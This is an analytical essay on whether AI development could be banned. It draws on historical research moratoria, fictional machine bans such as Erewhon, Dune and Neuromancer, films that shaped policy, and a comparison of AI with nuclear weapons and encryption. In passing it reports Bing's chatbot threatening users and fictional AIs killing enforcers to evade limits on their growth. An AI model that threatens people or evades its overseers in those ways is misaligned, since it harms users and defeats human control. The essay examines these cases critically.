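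Having only a few laboratories made agreement easier but did not guarantee it. Szilard needed only a few groups to agree, but one refusal ruined his plan in 1939. Berg's committee had to persuade many more people, but publishing their results early could not have started an arms race, and everyone expected to resume work soon. The funders and journals these scientists depended on could also have penalized anyone who broke the agreement.

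The recombinant DNA pause also came before there was an industry to resist it. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. A request to stop would have met much stronger opposition a few years later, as requests to stop AI development now do from the companies building it.

Revulsion can deter research even where laws are patchy, as it has with human cloning. It did not deter He Jiankui, who expected fame for creating gene-edited babies. Campaigners against mirror life cannot count on revulsion either, because most people have never heard of mirror life and it would look like an ordinary microbe.

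The halts that ended on schedule had conditions that somebody could meet. Berg's committee could hold a conference, and officials could write a review policy, regardless of how risky the experiments were. Conditions such as "broad social consensus" and "compelling evidence" address the real concern more directly, but nobody has the authority to declare that either exists. For mirror life, at least, scientists can look for some of the evidence without making the organism, by testing how immune cells respond to mirror molecules.

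## What do novels about forbidden thinking machines depict?

No country has ever outlawed a machine for being too intelligent, so people who want to picture such a law usually borrow one from fiction. Novelists have imagined such bans for more than 150 years. Readers often misremember the details, especially those of the most famous ban, and the details greatly affect what the bans are about.

### Butler's letter and *Erewhon*

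In June 1863 The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". Its author was Samuel Butler, an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life. He argued that they had developed far faster than any animal had evolved, from the simple lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship in the world. He concluded that people were creating their own successors. He expected humanity to survive, because machines need people to feed and repair them, but thought people would become to machines what dogs and horses are to people, and would probably be quite comfortable.

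Butler's letter ends with a call for "war to the death" against every machine. He took the objection that people could no longer manage without machines as proof that their servitude had begun, so that objection could not count against his argument.

Butler reworked the letter into three chapters of *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country hidden behind mountains. The narrator finds a people living roughly as Europeans did in the twelfth or thirteenth century. A magistrate finds a watch on him, looks at it with hatred and leads him to a museum of rusted steam engines and broken clocks. The country once had better machines than Victorian England, but 400 or 500 years earlier (the novel gives both figures), a professor wrote a book that persuaded people to destroy them.

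In *The Book of the Machines*, the professor fears the speed at which machines are changing, not any machine that already exists. He argues that an observer of the young, molten Earth would have thought consciousness could never arise there, yet it did, so nobody can rule out that it will arise in machines. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for 20 million years, and points out that machines have made enormous progress in the last thousand alone and may have another 20 million years ahead of them.

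He answers the objection that machines can't reproduce without human help by pointing out that red clover can't reproduce without bumblebees, and nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. Another objection is that machines exist only to serve people. He replies that a person who neglects to use and improve them loses out to competitors who do, so people will keep improving machines even if humanity as a whole would be better off stopping. The negotiators of the Baruch Plan later faced much the same difficulty, since whoever stopped first would fall behind. The professor also admits that stopping would be terrible, because the population has grown to depend on steam power, and taking it away would be like doubling the number of people without providing any more food. He treats this as a reason to hurry, because the harm from stopping will keep growing.

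The professor's weakest argument is his reply to people who would happily live as the machines' pets. He says only that the idea horrifies him as much as the idea that his remote ancestors were not human. Butler's readers had been arguing about Darwin for more than a decade, and many knew that those ancestors were not human. The professor relies on evolution throughout his book but rejects it for his own ancestors. A ban on these grounds depends on the premise that being surpassed is intolerable even when life is pleasant, which he never defends.

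The Erewhonians' law bans machines according to their age. The professor wants to destroy every invention of the last 300 years, and would have liked to go back another 200. After years of wrangling, the parties settle on 271 years, just far enough back to ban the mangle, a laundry machine popular with washerwomen. A machine's age is a weak guide to its danger, but officials can check it, which is also the main attraction of a threshold based on computing power. The law also forbids all further inventions and treats offenders as if they had typhus fever, a severe penalty in Erewhon, where courts send people to prison for being ill.

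A civil war follows and reportedly kills half the population. The opponents of machines win it with the help of machines. At the insistence of the country's Professors of Inconsistency and Evasion, they use every known improvement in weaponry, and they invent several new weapons during the fighting. Afterwards they set out to burn the engineers' workshops and all the books on mechanics, but they miss some of both. About 200 years before the narrator arrives, scholars begin to dig up old machines and work out what they did. By then nobody wants to use them, so the ban no longer depends on ignorance, and the authorities have so little need to enforce it that they can forgive a foreigner with a watch.

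This indifference ends in Butler's 1901 sequel, where the king has the laws repealed, partly because the queen wants a watch and partly because he expects machinery to bring in more revenue.

### Was Butler joking?

Some reviewers took the chapters on machines as an attack on Darwin. On 11 May 1872 Samuel Butler wrote to Darwin to apologise. He called the theory that machines would supplant humanity "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it "for mere fun". His real target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Bishop Joseph Butler defended Christianity by comparing it with the natural world. Samuel Butler had wanted to show how easily a clever writer could make nonsense sound plausible.

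That is strong evidence, though Butler had an obvious reason to play down the theory to a man he admired and seemed to have mocked. He had also kept returning to the theory, rewriting the 1863 letter for a London paper in 1865 and writing another article that looked at machines from a different point of view.

The second article became the basis of the only serious reply to the professor in *Erewhon*. Its author says that machines are extra limbs. A spade lengthens the forearm, a notebook holds part of a person's memory, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can share. Machines therefore can't replace humanity, because they are part of it. In a 1901 preface, Butler wrote that this idea had led him to the theory in his book *Life and Habit*, which he believed to be "quite sound". The case against the ban loses the debate in Erewhon, but if Butler meant any of the machine chapters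 seriously, it was probably that case.

Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, leaves open how seriously Butler wanted readers to take him, but still examines his arguments. In Atmore's reading, the central argument is about mutual dependence. People keep machines only while they are useful, but once people can't survive without them, it becomes hard to tell whether people are keeping the machines or the machines are keeping people. This argument doesn't require machines to be conscious or to want anything, so it holds even if the rest is a joke.

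### The revolt in *Dune*

The best-known fictional ban comes from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965), which takes place in a far future without computers. More than ten thousand years earlier, people destroyed them in a revolt called the Butlerian Jihad, a name that Sci Phi Journal traces to Samuel Butler, who wrote *Erewhon*. Herbert's glossary describes the revolt as a 93-year crusade against "computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots". It left a commandment in the main scripture of Herbert's universe: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind."

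Herbert's six *Dune* novels contain only scattered remarks about the revolt, mostly from characters who live thousands of years later. A fan's commentary called *Dune notes* collects many of them. Early in the first novel, an old woman tells the hero, Paul Atreides, that people once handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but were instead enslaved by other people who had machines. In a later book, the emperor Leto II, who has inherited his ancestors' memories, says that the rebels were fighting a "machine-attitude" as much as the machines. He also remembers a preacher who told the rebels that humans must "set their own guidelines".

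None of these characters mentions machines that killed people, and the commentary concludes that the revolt was not a war against murderous robots. That conclusion rests partly on what the characters don't say, and the glossary's reference to "conscious robots" leaves some room for doubt. But it fits what Herbert wrote outside the novels. In *Without Me You're Nothing*, a guide to home computers, he answered the fear that computer intelligence would defeat human intelligence with "it ain't gonna happen". He was more worried about the power structures that grow up around computers.

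Popular Science's *‘Dune’ tried to warn us against AI* similarly describes a revolt against a ruling class of technocrats, which is more than Herbert spelled out. The magazine also doubts that he intended a warning. A ban on computers let him write about people and power without having to imagine the AI of the distant future.

The commandment is narrower than it might seem, since people in *Dune* still have spaceships, force fields and nuclear weapons. It is also vague, because a machine could resemble a mind in many ways, and even believers disagree about the wording. The old woman tells Paul that the scripture should have forbidden machines that "counterfeit" a human mind. No inspectors enforce the commandment. It works mainly as a religious taboo, strong enough that even a fencing machine carries a hint of old immorality.

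People trained other people to do the work of computers. Mentats are human computers who advise rulers and calculate for them. The Spacing Guild's navigators take a drug, the spice melange, that lets them foresee a safe course between the stars. The Bene Gesserit, an order of women with extraordinary control over their bodies and voices, practise politics and secretly breed noble families. The old woman, who belongs to this order, says the revolt did humanity good because it "took away a crutch" and forced human minds to develop.

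After the ban in Dune, an emperor and a few great noble houses rule everyone else by inheritance. The Guild has a monopoly on travel between the stars, and its navigators depend on a drug that comes from one desert planet. Paul can therefore seize the empire by threatening to destroy the supply. SlashFilm's *What Happened To The Thinking Machines In The Dune Universe* presents this order as an attempt to fill the gap that the machines left. Herbert was less definite about the cause, but people who had rebelled against the owners of machines ended up under dukes and monopolists.

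The planet Ix gets around the ban. According to Herbert's glossary, Ix and another planet, Richese, escaped the worst of the revolt and remained the leaders in machine technology. The Ixians sell powerful customers devices that break the commandment or come very close to breaking it. Leto II, who rules as a god and nominally upholds the taboo, uses an Ixian machine to record his thoughts. In the later novels, Ixian navigation machines end the Guild's monopoly. The taboo lasts for thousands of years but weakens whenever somebody important has enough to gain from ignoring it.

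Herbert eventually imagined machines that could exterminate humanity, but he put them in the future. In *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), Leto shows a young woman a vision of machines hunting down the last people in their burrows. *Dune notes* connects the vision with Ixian attempts to build weapons that find their own targets. Ten thousand years of prohibition have not removed the danger. Instead of making the ban stricter, Leto breeds people whom nobody can find by foreseeing the future, and he arranges for humanity to scatter so widely that no single threat could reach everyone.

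### The robot war in the later books

Many people who refer to the Butlerian Jihad have in mind a different story, from the prequels that Herbert's son Brian and the novelist Kevin J. Anderson wrote after Herbert died in 1986. In *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad* (2002), an artificial mind called Omnius rules most of humanity through robots. As SlashFilm recounts, a robot named Erasmus throws a baby, Manion Butler, from a tower. The baby's mother, Serena, attacks a robot guard, and an uprising begins. The machines release a plague that kills billions, nuclear weapons leave Earth uninhabitable, and the humans finally win at the planet Corrin. In a later prequel, mobs who call themselves Butlerians enforce the ban and also smash harmless technology.

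Brian Herbert and Anderson have said that they found notes by Frank Herbert and used them in other books of the series. Fans quoted in *Dune notes* doubt that Frank Herbert ever planned a robot tyrant. The scholar Willis McNelly recalled that he and Frank Herbert had discussed co-writing a prequel about the revolt, based on the account in *The Dune Encyclopedia* (1984), which McNelly edited. In that account, a woman named Jehanne Butler starts the revolt after discovering that a hospital's computer had her healthy unborn child aborted. That computer abuses its power over people, but it is very different from Omnius and his armies.

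The two main versions of the story would justify different laws. If the danger is that machines turn on their makers, a government could safely permit one that reliably obeyed them. In Frank Herbert's version, the machines apparently did obey, which made their owners powerful enough to enslave everyone else, so his rebels would have destroyed even a perfectly controllable AI.

### *Neuromancer*, Asimov and *Picard*

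In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), AI systems are legal, and one even has limited Swiss citizenship, but they may not make themselves more intelligent. Each is wired to a device that can destroy it if it tries. An international force, the Turing police, watches for violations and can arrest people who help. Gibson doesn't explain what led governments to set up the force.

A rich family's company gets around these rules by building two AIs that could merge into something much greater. One of them, Wintermute, hires criminals to remove the barriers between them. When three Turing agents arrest the hacker Case, Wintermute kills them, and the merger goes ahead. The police understood the threat and found the right man, but Wintermute could plan further ahead than they could. The result they were trying to prevent is oddly undramatic, as the new mind takes little interest in people and ordinary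 life goes on.

In Isaac Asimov's story collection *I, Robot* (1950), most governments forbid the use of robots on Earth between 2003 and 2007, except for research. The ban follows opposition from trade unions, which fear for jobs, and from some religious groups, rather than a disaster. The robots' manufacturer sends them to work on other planets. Asimov thought hostility to robots was mostly prejudice, and he gave his robots built-in laws that stop them from harming people.

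His story *Evidence* (1946) is about enforcing the ban on robots. Opponents of a politician named Stephen Byerley accuse him of being a robot. He refuses to be X-rayed, citing his right to privacy, and wins the election after punching a heckler, which no robot could do to a human. Asimov's robot psychologist, Susan Calvin, points out that the heckler could have been a robot too. In the book's last story, Byerley leads a world government while stationary computers, which the ban doesn't cover, quietly manage the economy for humanity's good. Calvin is delighted by almost the same comfortable dependence that horrified Butler's professor.

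In the first season of the television series *Star Trek: Picard* (2020), android workers destroy a shipyard at Mars and kill more than 92,000 people. The Federation, an alliance of planets, bans the making of synthetic beings but still allows theoretical research. A leading researcher, Bruce Maddox, disappears and keeps building androids in secret on a remote planet. Fourteen years after the attack, the heroes discover that a secret society from the rival Romulan empire had sabotaged the androids at Mars to bring about a ban, because it believed that synthetic life would one day end all other life.

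That fear had some basis. The hidden androids learn of powerful machines beyond the galaxy that would exterminate organic life to protect synthetic life. Believing they are about to be killed, the androids nearly call these machines for help. The ban rests on a false account of a real disaster, and the persecution that comes with it almost causes the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Once the sabotage comes to light, the Federation lifts the ban.

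### Bans without negotiators

In *Picard* and in both versions of the Butlerian Jihad, people ban the machines after something terrible has happened. In *Erewhon*, they ban them before that point, but the ban itself starts a war. Only Asimov describes a ban that governments adopted early and without bloodshed, and he covers its politics in a few lines. Wars and massacres make better stories than lawmaking does, so this pattern probably reflects novelists' need for drama more than their expectations of what would happen.

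The novels describe few negotiations, and only briefly. The Erewhonians argue for years over their cut-off date, but Butler reports only the quarrel about the mangle. In an appendix to *Dune*, delegates from every large religion meet after the machines are gone to reconcile their faiths. They spend seven years agreeing on a common scripture, and riots break out over their work. None of the novels shows governments that distrust each other agreeing on what counts as a thinking machine, or inspectors visiting a laboratory that claims to have complied.

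Most of the stories also avoid the problem of rivals who keep the machines. Mountains cut Erewhon off from its neighbours, and Herbert's revolt swept through most of the inhabited universe. Asimov again comes closest to addressing the problem. In *The Caves of Steel* (1954), set long after *I, Robot*, people on an overcrowded Earth still hate robots, and a crowd nearly riots because a shoe shop employs them as clerks. The descendants of emigrants who embraced robots live on fifty other worlds. They are richer and better armed than the people of Earth, who largely have to do as they say.

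## Can a story guide policy?

In *The Caves of Steel*, the people of Earth hate robots and are poorer and weaker than the worlds that embraced them. Those worlds are ahead only because Asimov wrote the story that way, so their lead is not evidence that a country that bans AI alone would fall behind. In later novels he made them decline, while settlers from Earth spread across the Galaxy without robots. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named the mistake of drawing real conclusions from invented events in his essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, on the website Read the Sequences. When he tried to explain advanced AI, more than half the time people first brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He is one of the best-known people warning that superintelligence would kill everyone, so he has no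 reason to play down the danger.

Yudkowsky first argues that writers choose an outcome because it makes a good story. He quotes Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning. That may be much more likely than a war that human heroes win, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch.

Stories also need details. A forecaster can say "I don't know", or give several possibilities and a probability for each, while a novelist has to choose one outcome. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but also less likely to come true. If a plot depends on ten independent events, each with an 80 per cent chance, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11 per cent.

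Yudkowsky measures evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. If a future like the one in *The Matrix* is one of 2^100 equally likely futures, it would take about 98 bits of evidence to make it worth discussing, and only a few more to make it nearly certain. Someone who starts by asking whether AI will turn out like *The Matrix* has skipped finding almost all the evidence needed to single out that future.

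A vivid film then keeps people from considering other possibilities. People who have *The Terminator* in mind ask who would win a war against the robots, and forget to ask what other kinds of mind an AI might have or whether there would be a war. They cite the film as if it had happened on another planet, even though they don't take it for a prophecy. Yudkowsky once made this mistake himself. Someone had cited a not very powerful character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that connecting brains to computers would add little intelligence, and Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware. Then he remembered that the character was fictional. The novel was at most weak evidence of what Vinge expected.

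The same objection applies to people who cite fiction to argue that a ban would fail. The Turing police lose in *Neuromancer* because Gibson's plot needed the two AIs to merge, and Maddox evades the ban in *Picard* because the series needed androids. Neither story is evidence about what real inspectors could do.

### What a story can do without being likely

Yudkowsky also thinks that borrowed stories stop people from using their own imagination. They can, but a story can also introduce someone to a new idea. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in *The World Set Free* (1914), which Szilard read in 1932. Szilard later recalled that he had wanted to keep his patent on the chain reaction secret because Wells had shown him what it would mean. The novel gave him no reason to believe that a chain reaction would work, and Wells got the details wrong, such as having his bombs explode for weeks. A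 story can raise a possibility just by describing something that could happen, but anyone who wants to act on it needs to find out from other sources how likely it is.

A thought experiment doesn't need to be possible in practice. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines a runaway trolley that will kill one conscious person unless the driver diverts it towards five zombies, beings that behave like people but have no inner experience. Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, quotes him as saying that most people would divert it. The philosopher John Danaher disagrees with that choice, because he thinks anything that behaves just like a person deserves the same treatment. They can argue about the case without believing that zombies exist, because the question is whether consciousness is what matters morally.

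In *Strange Intelligence*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel does something similar with invented AI "monsters". One kind benefits greatly from harming others, which is a problem for the view that people should maximise total welfare. Another can split and merge at will, so it would be hard to say how many votes it should get if it divided into a million copies before an election.

The novels about forbidden machines can work in the same way. Frank Herbert's machines seem obedient, so readers can test whether they object to superintelligence only because it might escape control. But novels are less reliable than philosophers' cases, because a novelist also decides whom readers will like and what the characters get wrong. The ban in *Picard* rests on a lie, so viewers who dislike it may still accept a ban that is honestly justified.

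Fiction also supplies words, and these don't depend on the story being likely either. "Butlerian Jihad" is a short name for a permanent ban on principle. Such words can also imply a judgement without giving a reason. After an English professor coined "Frankenfood" in 1992, people could condemn a genetically modified crop without saying what was wrong with it. On the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the writer Annalee Newitz complained that Asimov's laws of robotics had become "almost dogma" among AI researchers, although Newitz thinks they amount to a recipe for enslavement. When the columnist Ross Douthat interviewed an AI researcher about a detailed forecast, one of his opening questions was when Skynet, the hostile computer in *The Terminator*, would be fully operational.

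### Films and novels that reached policymakers

The best-documented case of a film affecting policy is *WarGames*, in which a teenager hacks into an American military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Kaplan reconstructed the events from interviews and documents in the Reagan Library in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016). President Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened nationwide. The following Wednesday, at a meeting about arms talks, he described the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. A week later Vessey answered, "the problem is much worse than you think". Fifteen months after asking the question, Reagan signed a classified directive on computer security, NSDD-145.

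The film was realistic because its writers had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist who had warned about insecure networks in 1967. Ware told them that some officers left a port open on military computers so that they could work from home at weekends. The film prompted Reagan's question, but people who knew the real computers answered it. Donald Latham, the official who investigated, was a friend of Ware's and knew that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications systems for years, and that other countries could learn to do the same.

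Later accounts, such as New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*, largely follow Kaplan, so they add little independent support. His version is still convincing because it gives a sequence of dated events that ends in a directive. The film's effect on legislation is less clear. According to BGR's *Ronald Reagan's Landmark Cybersecurity Policies Were Influenced By A Classic '80s Techno-Thriller*, members of Congress watched clips at hearings on computer security. But they also had a real case to worry about, because teenagers from Milwaukee had broken into computers at Los Alamos and elsewhere that summer. The directive that the film had set in motion put the NSA in charge of protecting private computers as well as the government's. Representative Jack Brooks didn't want a spy agency in that role, and he got Congress to pass a law that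 overrode it.

The evidence for *The Day After* is weaker. ABC broadcast this drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas on 20 November 1983, and around 100 million Americans watched it. Reagan had seen a tape on 10 October, and wrote in his diary that day that it was "very effective" and left him "greatly depressed". Craig's *The Day After* (2023) lists the film among the events that autumn that led to "a stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy towards the Soviet Union. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists called it a turning point and linked it to the missile treaty of 1987.

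But in the same diary entry, quoted in War History Online's *The Movie ‘The Day After’ Put Ronald Reagan In Damage Control*, Reagan went on to conclude that the country must do all it can "to have a deterrent" and to prevent nuclear war. That was already his policy, and Gizmodo reads the entry as a sign that the film confirmed his views. In March, months before he saw the film, he had said that he wanted to make nuclear weapons obsolete. Three days after the broadcast, new American missiles began to arrive in West Germany. In the Open University's *The Day After 40 years on*, the historian Luc-André Brunet says he thinks it an exaggeration to say that the film changed the course of the Cold War, and treats it as one influence among many. That seems right, since the diary shows that the film upset Reagan but not that he would have acted differently without it.

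Politicians have cited novels in debates over genetics, but it is harder to show that the novels changed anything. During the 1976 dispute over recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, asked whether the research was the answer to Dr Frankenstein's dream. The city's review board still recommended letting the work proceed. In August 2001 President George W. Bush mentioned Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), in which the state breeds people in hatcheries, in a speech announcing limits on federal funding for embryonic stem cell research. Jay Lefkowitz, an aide who worked on the policy, later recalled reading passages aloud in the Oval Office and seeing their effect on the president. But Bush had opposed funding research that destroys embryos during his 2000 campaign, so the novel may only have given him a way to explain what he already believed.

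### Calls for a real Butlerian Jihad

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, published *We Need a Butlerian Jihad against AI* in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, on 30 June 2021. He began by arguing that adding up the expected value of possible futures gives opponents of AI no firm basis for a ban, because one can argue as easily that AI will bring wonderful hospitals and endless leisure as that robots will hunt people to death.

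Hoel therefore looked for an objection that would hold even if everything went well. He argued that "strong AI", AI with general abilities like a person's, is "immoral in and of itself". In his view, its owners could do little with it except keep it as a slave, and it would be an "abomination" because it had not evolved as living things have. He added that developers would produce defective minds on the way to a good one. Many people reject human-animal hybrids without weighing harms against benefits, and Hoel wanted them to treat strong AI the same way. He would require a company to show that its system was specialised, could not pass certain general tests and was not conscious in the way humans are.

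This argument doesn't depend on *Dune* being plausible. Hoel takes from the novel the idea of a commandment, a rule that people keep because breaking it is wrong. The weak part is the word "abomination", which won't persuade anyone who doesn't already share the feeling. One reader asked why it would be immoral to use machines as slaves, and another pointed out that people had used similar reasoning to ban embryonic stem cell research. If the machine has no experiences, it is hard to see whom its owner would wrong. Hoel replied that intelligence without consciousness would raise moral problems too, but those problems seem to lie mostly in what such a machine might do, so the argument would again rest on consequences, which he had wanted to avoid.

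By 2023 he was relying on them openly. In *I am Bing, and I am evil*, written after Microsoft's new chatbot had threatened and insulted users, he compared building AI to a tribe of Neanderthals welcoming *Homo sapiens* into its camp. He also objected to expected value on different grounds, suggesting that Sam Altman of OpenAI was making the same sort of bet as Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Bankman-Fried's customers lost their savings, but Hoel argued that everyone would die if Altman lost his bet. This objection concerns who may gamble with other people's lives, and it would stand even if strong AI were not wrong in itself. Hoel again invoked the Butlerian Jihad, but he wanted petitions and disruptive protest, and rejected violence as immoral and self-defeating.

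In *A Proposal to ban AI research as “A Sound of Thunder”*, Jetse de Vries found a practical flaw in Hoel's original proposal. A developer can't show that a system fails a test for consciousness without first building and testing it. If it passes, somebody has to decide whether to destroy a conscious being. De Vries also estimated that self-driving cars could save 135,000 lives a year, a tenth of all road deaths. He then argued from a story too, Ray Bradbury's *A Sound of Thunder*, in which a time traveller crushes a butterfly and comes home to find that a different man has won an election. De Vries thought a ban on AI might similarly prevent a better future. But building AI might also prevent it, and we can't learn from Bradbury's story which act would do the damage.

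An essay in the magazine Compact (2023) took more from *Dune* than Hoel did. Its case for an indefinite ban on most advanced AI is mainly about jobs and doesn't depend on the novel. But the essay also presents the Mentats and the Guild's navigators as examples of what people might achieve without thinking machines, and it hopes for a similar revival of human thought. This is the fallacy Yudkowsky described. Herbert's characters are fictional, and they also had the help of imaginary drugs. A ban might sharpen people's minds, but the evidence would have to come from real people who stopped using a tool.

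James Poulos, a Christian conservative and an editor at Blaze Media, opposes such a revolt, although some people assumed he supported one after his book *Human Forever* came out in 2021. In *Against the Butlerian Jihad!*, he argues that for about 500 years the West has fought wars that seemed important enough to excuse any means, and that millions of people died as a result. He fears that a holy war against machines would be another. He also doubts that a story set in a universe without Christ can offer spiritual guidance about technology. He would prefer people to press the "off" button freely, out of love for the humanity God gave them.

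The history of religious war is real evidence against crusades, but it has much less bearing on a ban that a parliament passes and courts enforce. Poulos also says that "probably the most important detail" of the Jihad is that people had to destroy Earth with nuclear weapons to defeat the machines. That detail comes from the prequels, and even if Frank Herbert had written it, it would not be evidence of how much harm a real ban would do.

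In *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), the law professor Simon Chesterman uses *Dune* mostly as a label. He discusses laws that would forbid anyone to create systems capable of unrestricted self-learning, self-replication or setting their own goals, and calls this "a legalized Butlerian Jihad". He thinks such a ban has moral clarity but would be hard to carry out, because work could move underground or abroad and because likeness to a human mind is hard to define in law. Those difficulties don't depend on the novel. Chesterman also draws a lesson from the Jihad, that people should fear handing over their judgement more than they fear intelligence. Readers can accept or reject that as a value without believing anything about the future.

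### When a danger sounds like science fiction

Critics of a ban often point to films as well. A reply to Andrea Miotti in Persuasion calls the idea of AI escaping control and wiping out humanity "a persistent trope of science fiction". *AI Risks* (2023), published on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, also says the warnings sound like science fiction, but adds that the people making them are serious. An essay from the Social Science Research Council compares AI doom to religious prophecy, in which a warning is followed by a time of trials and then a threat to humanity's survival. But these resemblances don't show whether the warnings are true, because a warning about an asteroid would have much the same plot whether or not the asteroid was there.

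Evidence supports a claim only if we would be more likely to see it when the claim is true than when it is false. Studios would have made films about robot revolts whether or not a revolt was likely, because a walking, shooting enemy looks good on screen, so the films barely change the odds that one will happen. *WarGames* was a better guide than most because Ware had told its writers how the real computers worked, but in that case the evidence was Ware's knowledge rather than the story.

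Critics can fairly tell someone who fears AI only because of *The Terminator* to stop relying on the film. But that criticism doesn't apply to people who have other arguments, and some of the people most worried about AI never took the film's plot seriously. The New Atlantis' *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence* reports that the theorists who first worked on making AI behave morally considered stories of robot uprisings childish.

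The *Persuasion* critic also argues that intelligence is not a single quantity on which machines could overtake people, and that self-improvement eventually levels off, as nearly all processes do. Whether either point is right does not depend on how many films there are about robots. The critic then asks readers to replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and notice how much more plausible it sounds. AI that could design a deadly virus, for example, might also design a vaccine. The possible benefit is a serious reason to hesitate over a ban, but how plausible a claim sounds is a poor measure of how likely it is to come true.

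The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that the superintelligence people fear, which pursues one goal and ignores everything else, resembles modern capitalism. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) accepted the likeness but explained it more generally. Evolution favours whatever reproduces, markets favour whatever makes money, and a machine built to maximise something might be just as single-minded. On that view, the likeness doesn't show that the fear of AI is imaginary.

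Stories might change what AI does, because chatbots learn from enormous amounts of text, including fiction about machines that turn on people. Cold Takes' *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk* suggests that Microsoft's chatbot may have been "acting out a kind of story it's seen before" rather than pursuing goals of its own, and warns that this could be dangerous too. Researchers could test this explanation, unlike the plot of a novel, by changing the text a model learns from and observing how it behaves.

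H. G. Wells had written about atomic bombs before Szilard began to worry about them in the 1930s, so a sceptic could have correctly said that Szilard sounded like Wells. But Wells had also written about a time machine, and people needed physics to judge which of the two inventions to worry about.

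## Where do the comparisons with AI break down?

Atomic bombs need uranium or plutonium, which gives governments a way to control them, because inspectors can keep track of those materials. Whether any precedent carries over to AI depends on similar practical facts, such as what developers need, what outsiders can see and how easily people can copy the result.

AI takes up two columns in the table below because training a model and running a finished one are such different activities. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. (This Barnett works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, and is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.)

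| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | CFCs | Encryption | Training a frontier AI model | A finished AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inputs | Uranium or plutonium, large plants | Ordinary laboratory equipment | Chemical plants | Any computer | Thousands of specialised chips | A few specialised chips |
| Ease of detection | Good at declared sites | Very poor | Good | Very poor | Good for the largest sites | Very poor |
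| Civilian use | Power, medicine | Vaccines, drugs | Cooling, foam, sprays | Most online business | Very broad | Very broad |
| Private ownership | Little | Little in weapons, much in equipment | Almost total | Mostly private by the 1990s | Almost total | Companies, and anyone who downloads a released model |
| Agreement about the danger | Strong after Hiroshima | Strong | Strong by the late 1980s | Weak | Weak | Weak |
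| Line between permitted and forbidden | Clear for a bomb, less so for enrichment | Depends on purpose | Clear (a list of chemicals) | Clear (key length) | Clear but indirect (computing operations) | None agreed |
| Ease of copying | Hard | Easy with a sample | Needs a factory | Trivial | Hard | Trivial |

Training a frontier model is much like making a nuclear weapon. It takes rare and expensive equipment, and the largest sites are hard to hide because they are so big and use so much power. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect in MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure whether governments could find one with 1,000, and think one with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

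A finished model is more like encryption software, because it is a set of files. Barnett puts the size of the top openly released models at about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Deleting a model is harder to verify than destroying nerve gas, because inspectors who watch a company delete one copy can't know how many others exist, and nobody has yet found a way to prove that none remain. Developers routinely make many copies during training, because they spread the model over many chips and save it repeatedly.

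Civilian use makes AI harder to restrict than nuclear weapons. A government can ban bombs and keep its power stations, but the same AI model that writes software for a bank may also be able to find flaws in the bank's security. The American government owned the country's bomb material by law from 1946, so in arms talks it was bargaining over its own property. A government that agreed to limit AI would instead be restricting private companies, which can lobby against the agreement and whose investors have paid for data centres in the expectation of better models. Private companies also made CFCs, but DuPont could sell its customers a substitute. An AI company could keep selling its existing models, but it has no obvious substitute for a more capable one.

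The line between permitted and forbidden AI is also indirect. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit the amount of computing used in training, which officials can measure in advance. This limit misses some gains, because developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it work on a problem for longer.

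### Four technologies and three kinds of AI

In a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer asked whether each precedent posed serious risks to security or safety, had both civilian and military uses, was hard for newcomers to develop, and depended on physical things that somebody could control. Only nuclear technology met all four conditions. Encryption was risky and had both kinds of use, but it was easy to develop and there was little for officials to seize. The internet seemed to pose few risks at first, so governments could leave most of its rules to engineers who shared an outlook and worked out common standards in the open.

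Vermeer concluded that the best model for governing AI depends on what AI turns out to be like. If it is dangerous, expensive and tied to physical equipment, something like nuclear governance may suit it. If it poses few risks, private standards may be enough. If it is dangerous but cheap, he warned governments against repeating the encryption controls and preferred shared norms like those geneticists developed.

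He presented these as separate scenarios, but the same model can move from one to the other. Training it is expensive, but it becomes cheap for everyone else once the company publishes it or others learn to make an equivalent for less. Nuclear-style controls therefore have to work before training finishes. After that, governments face a problem closer to controlling encryption.

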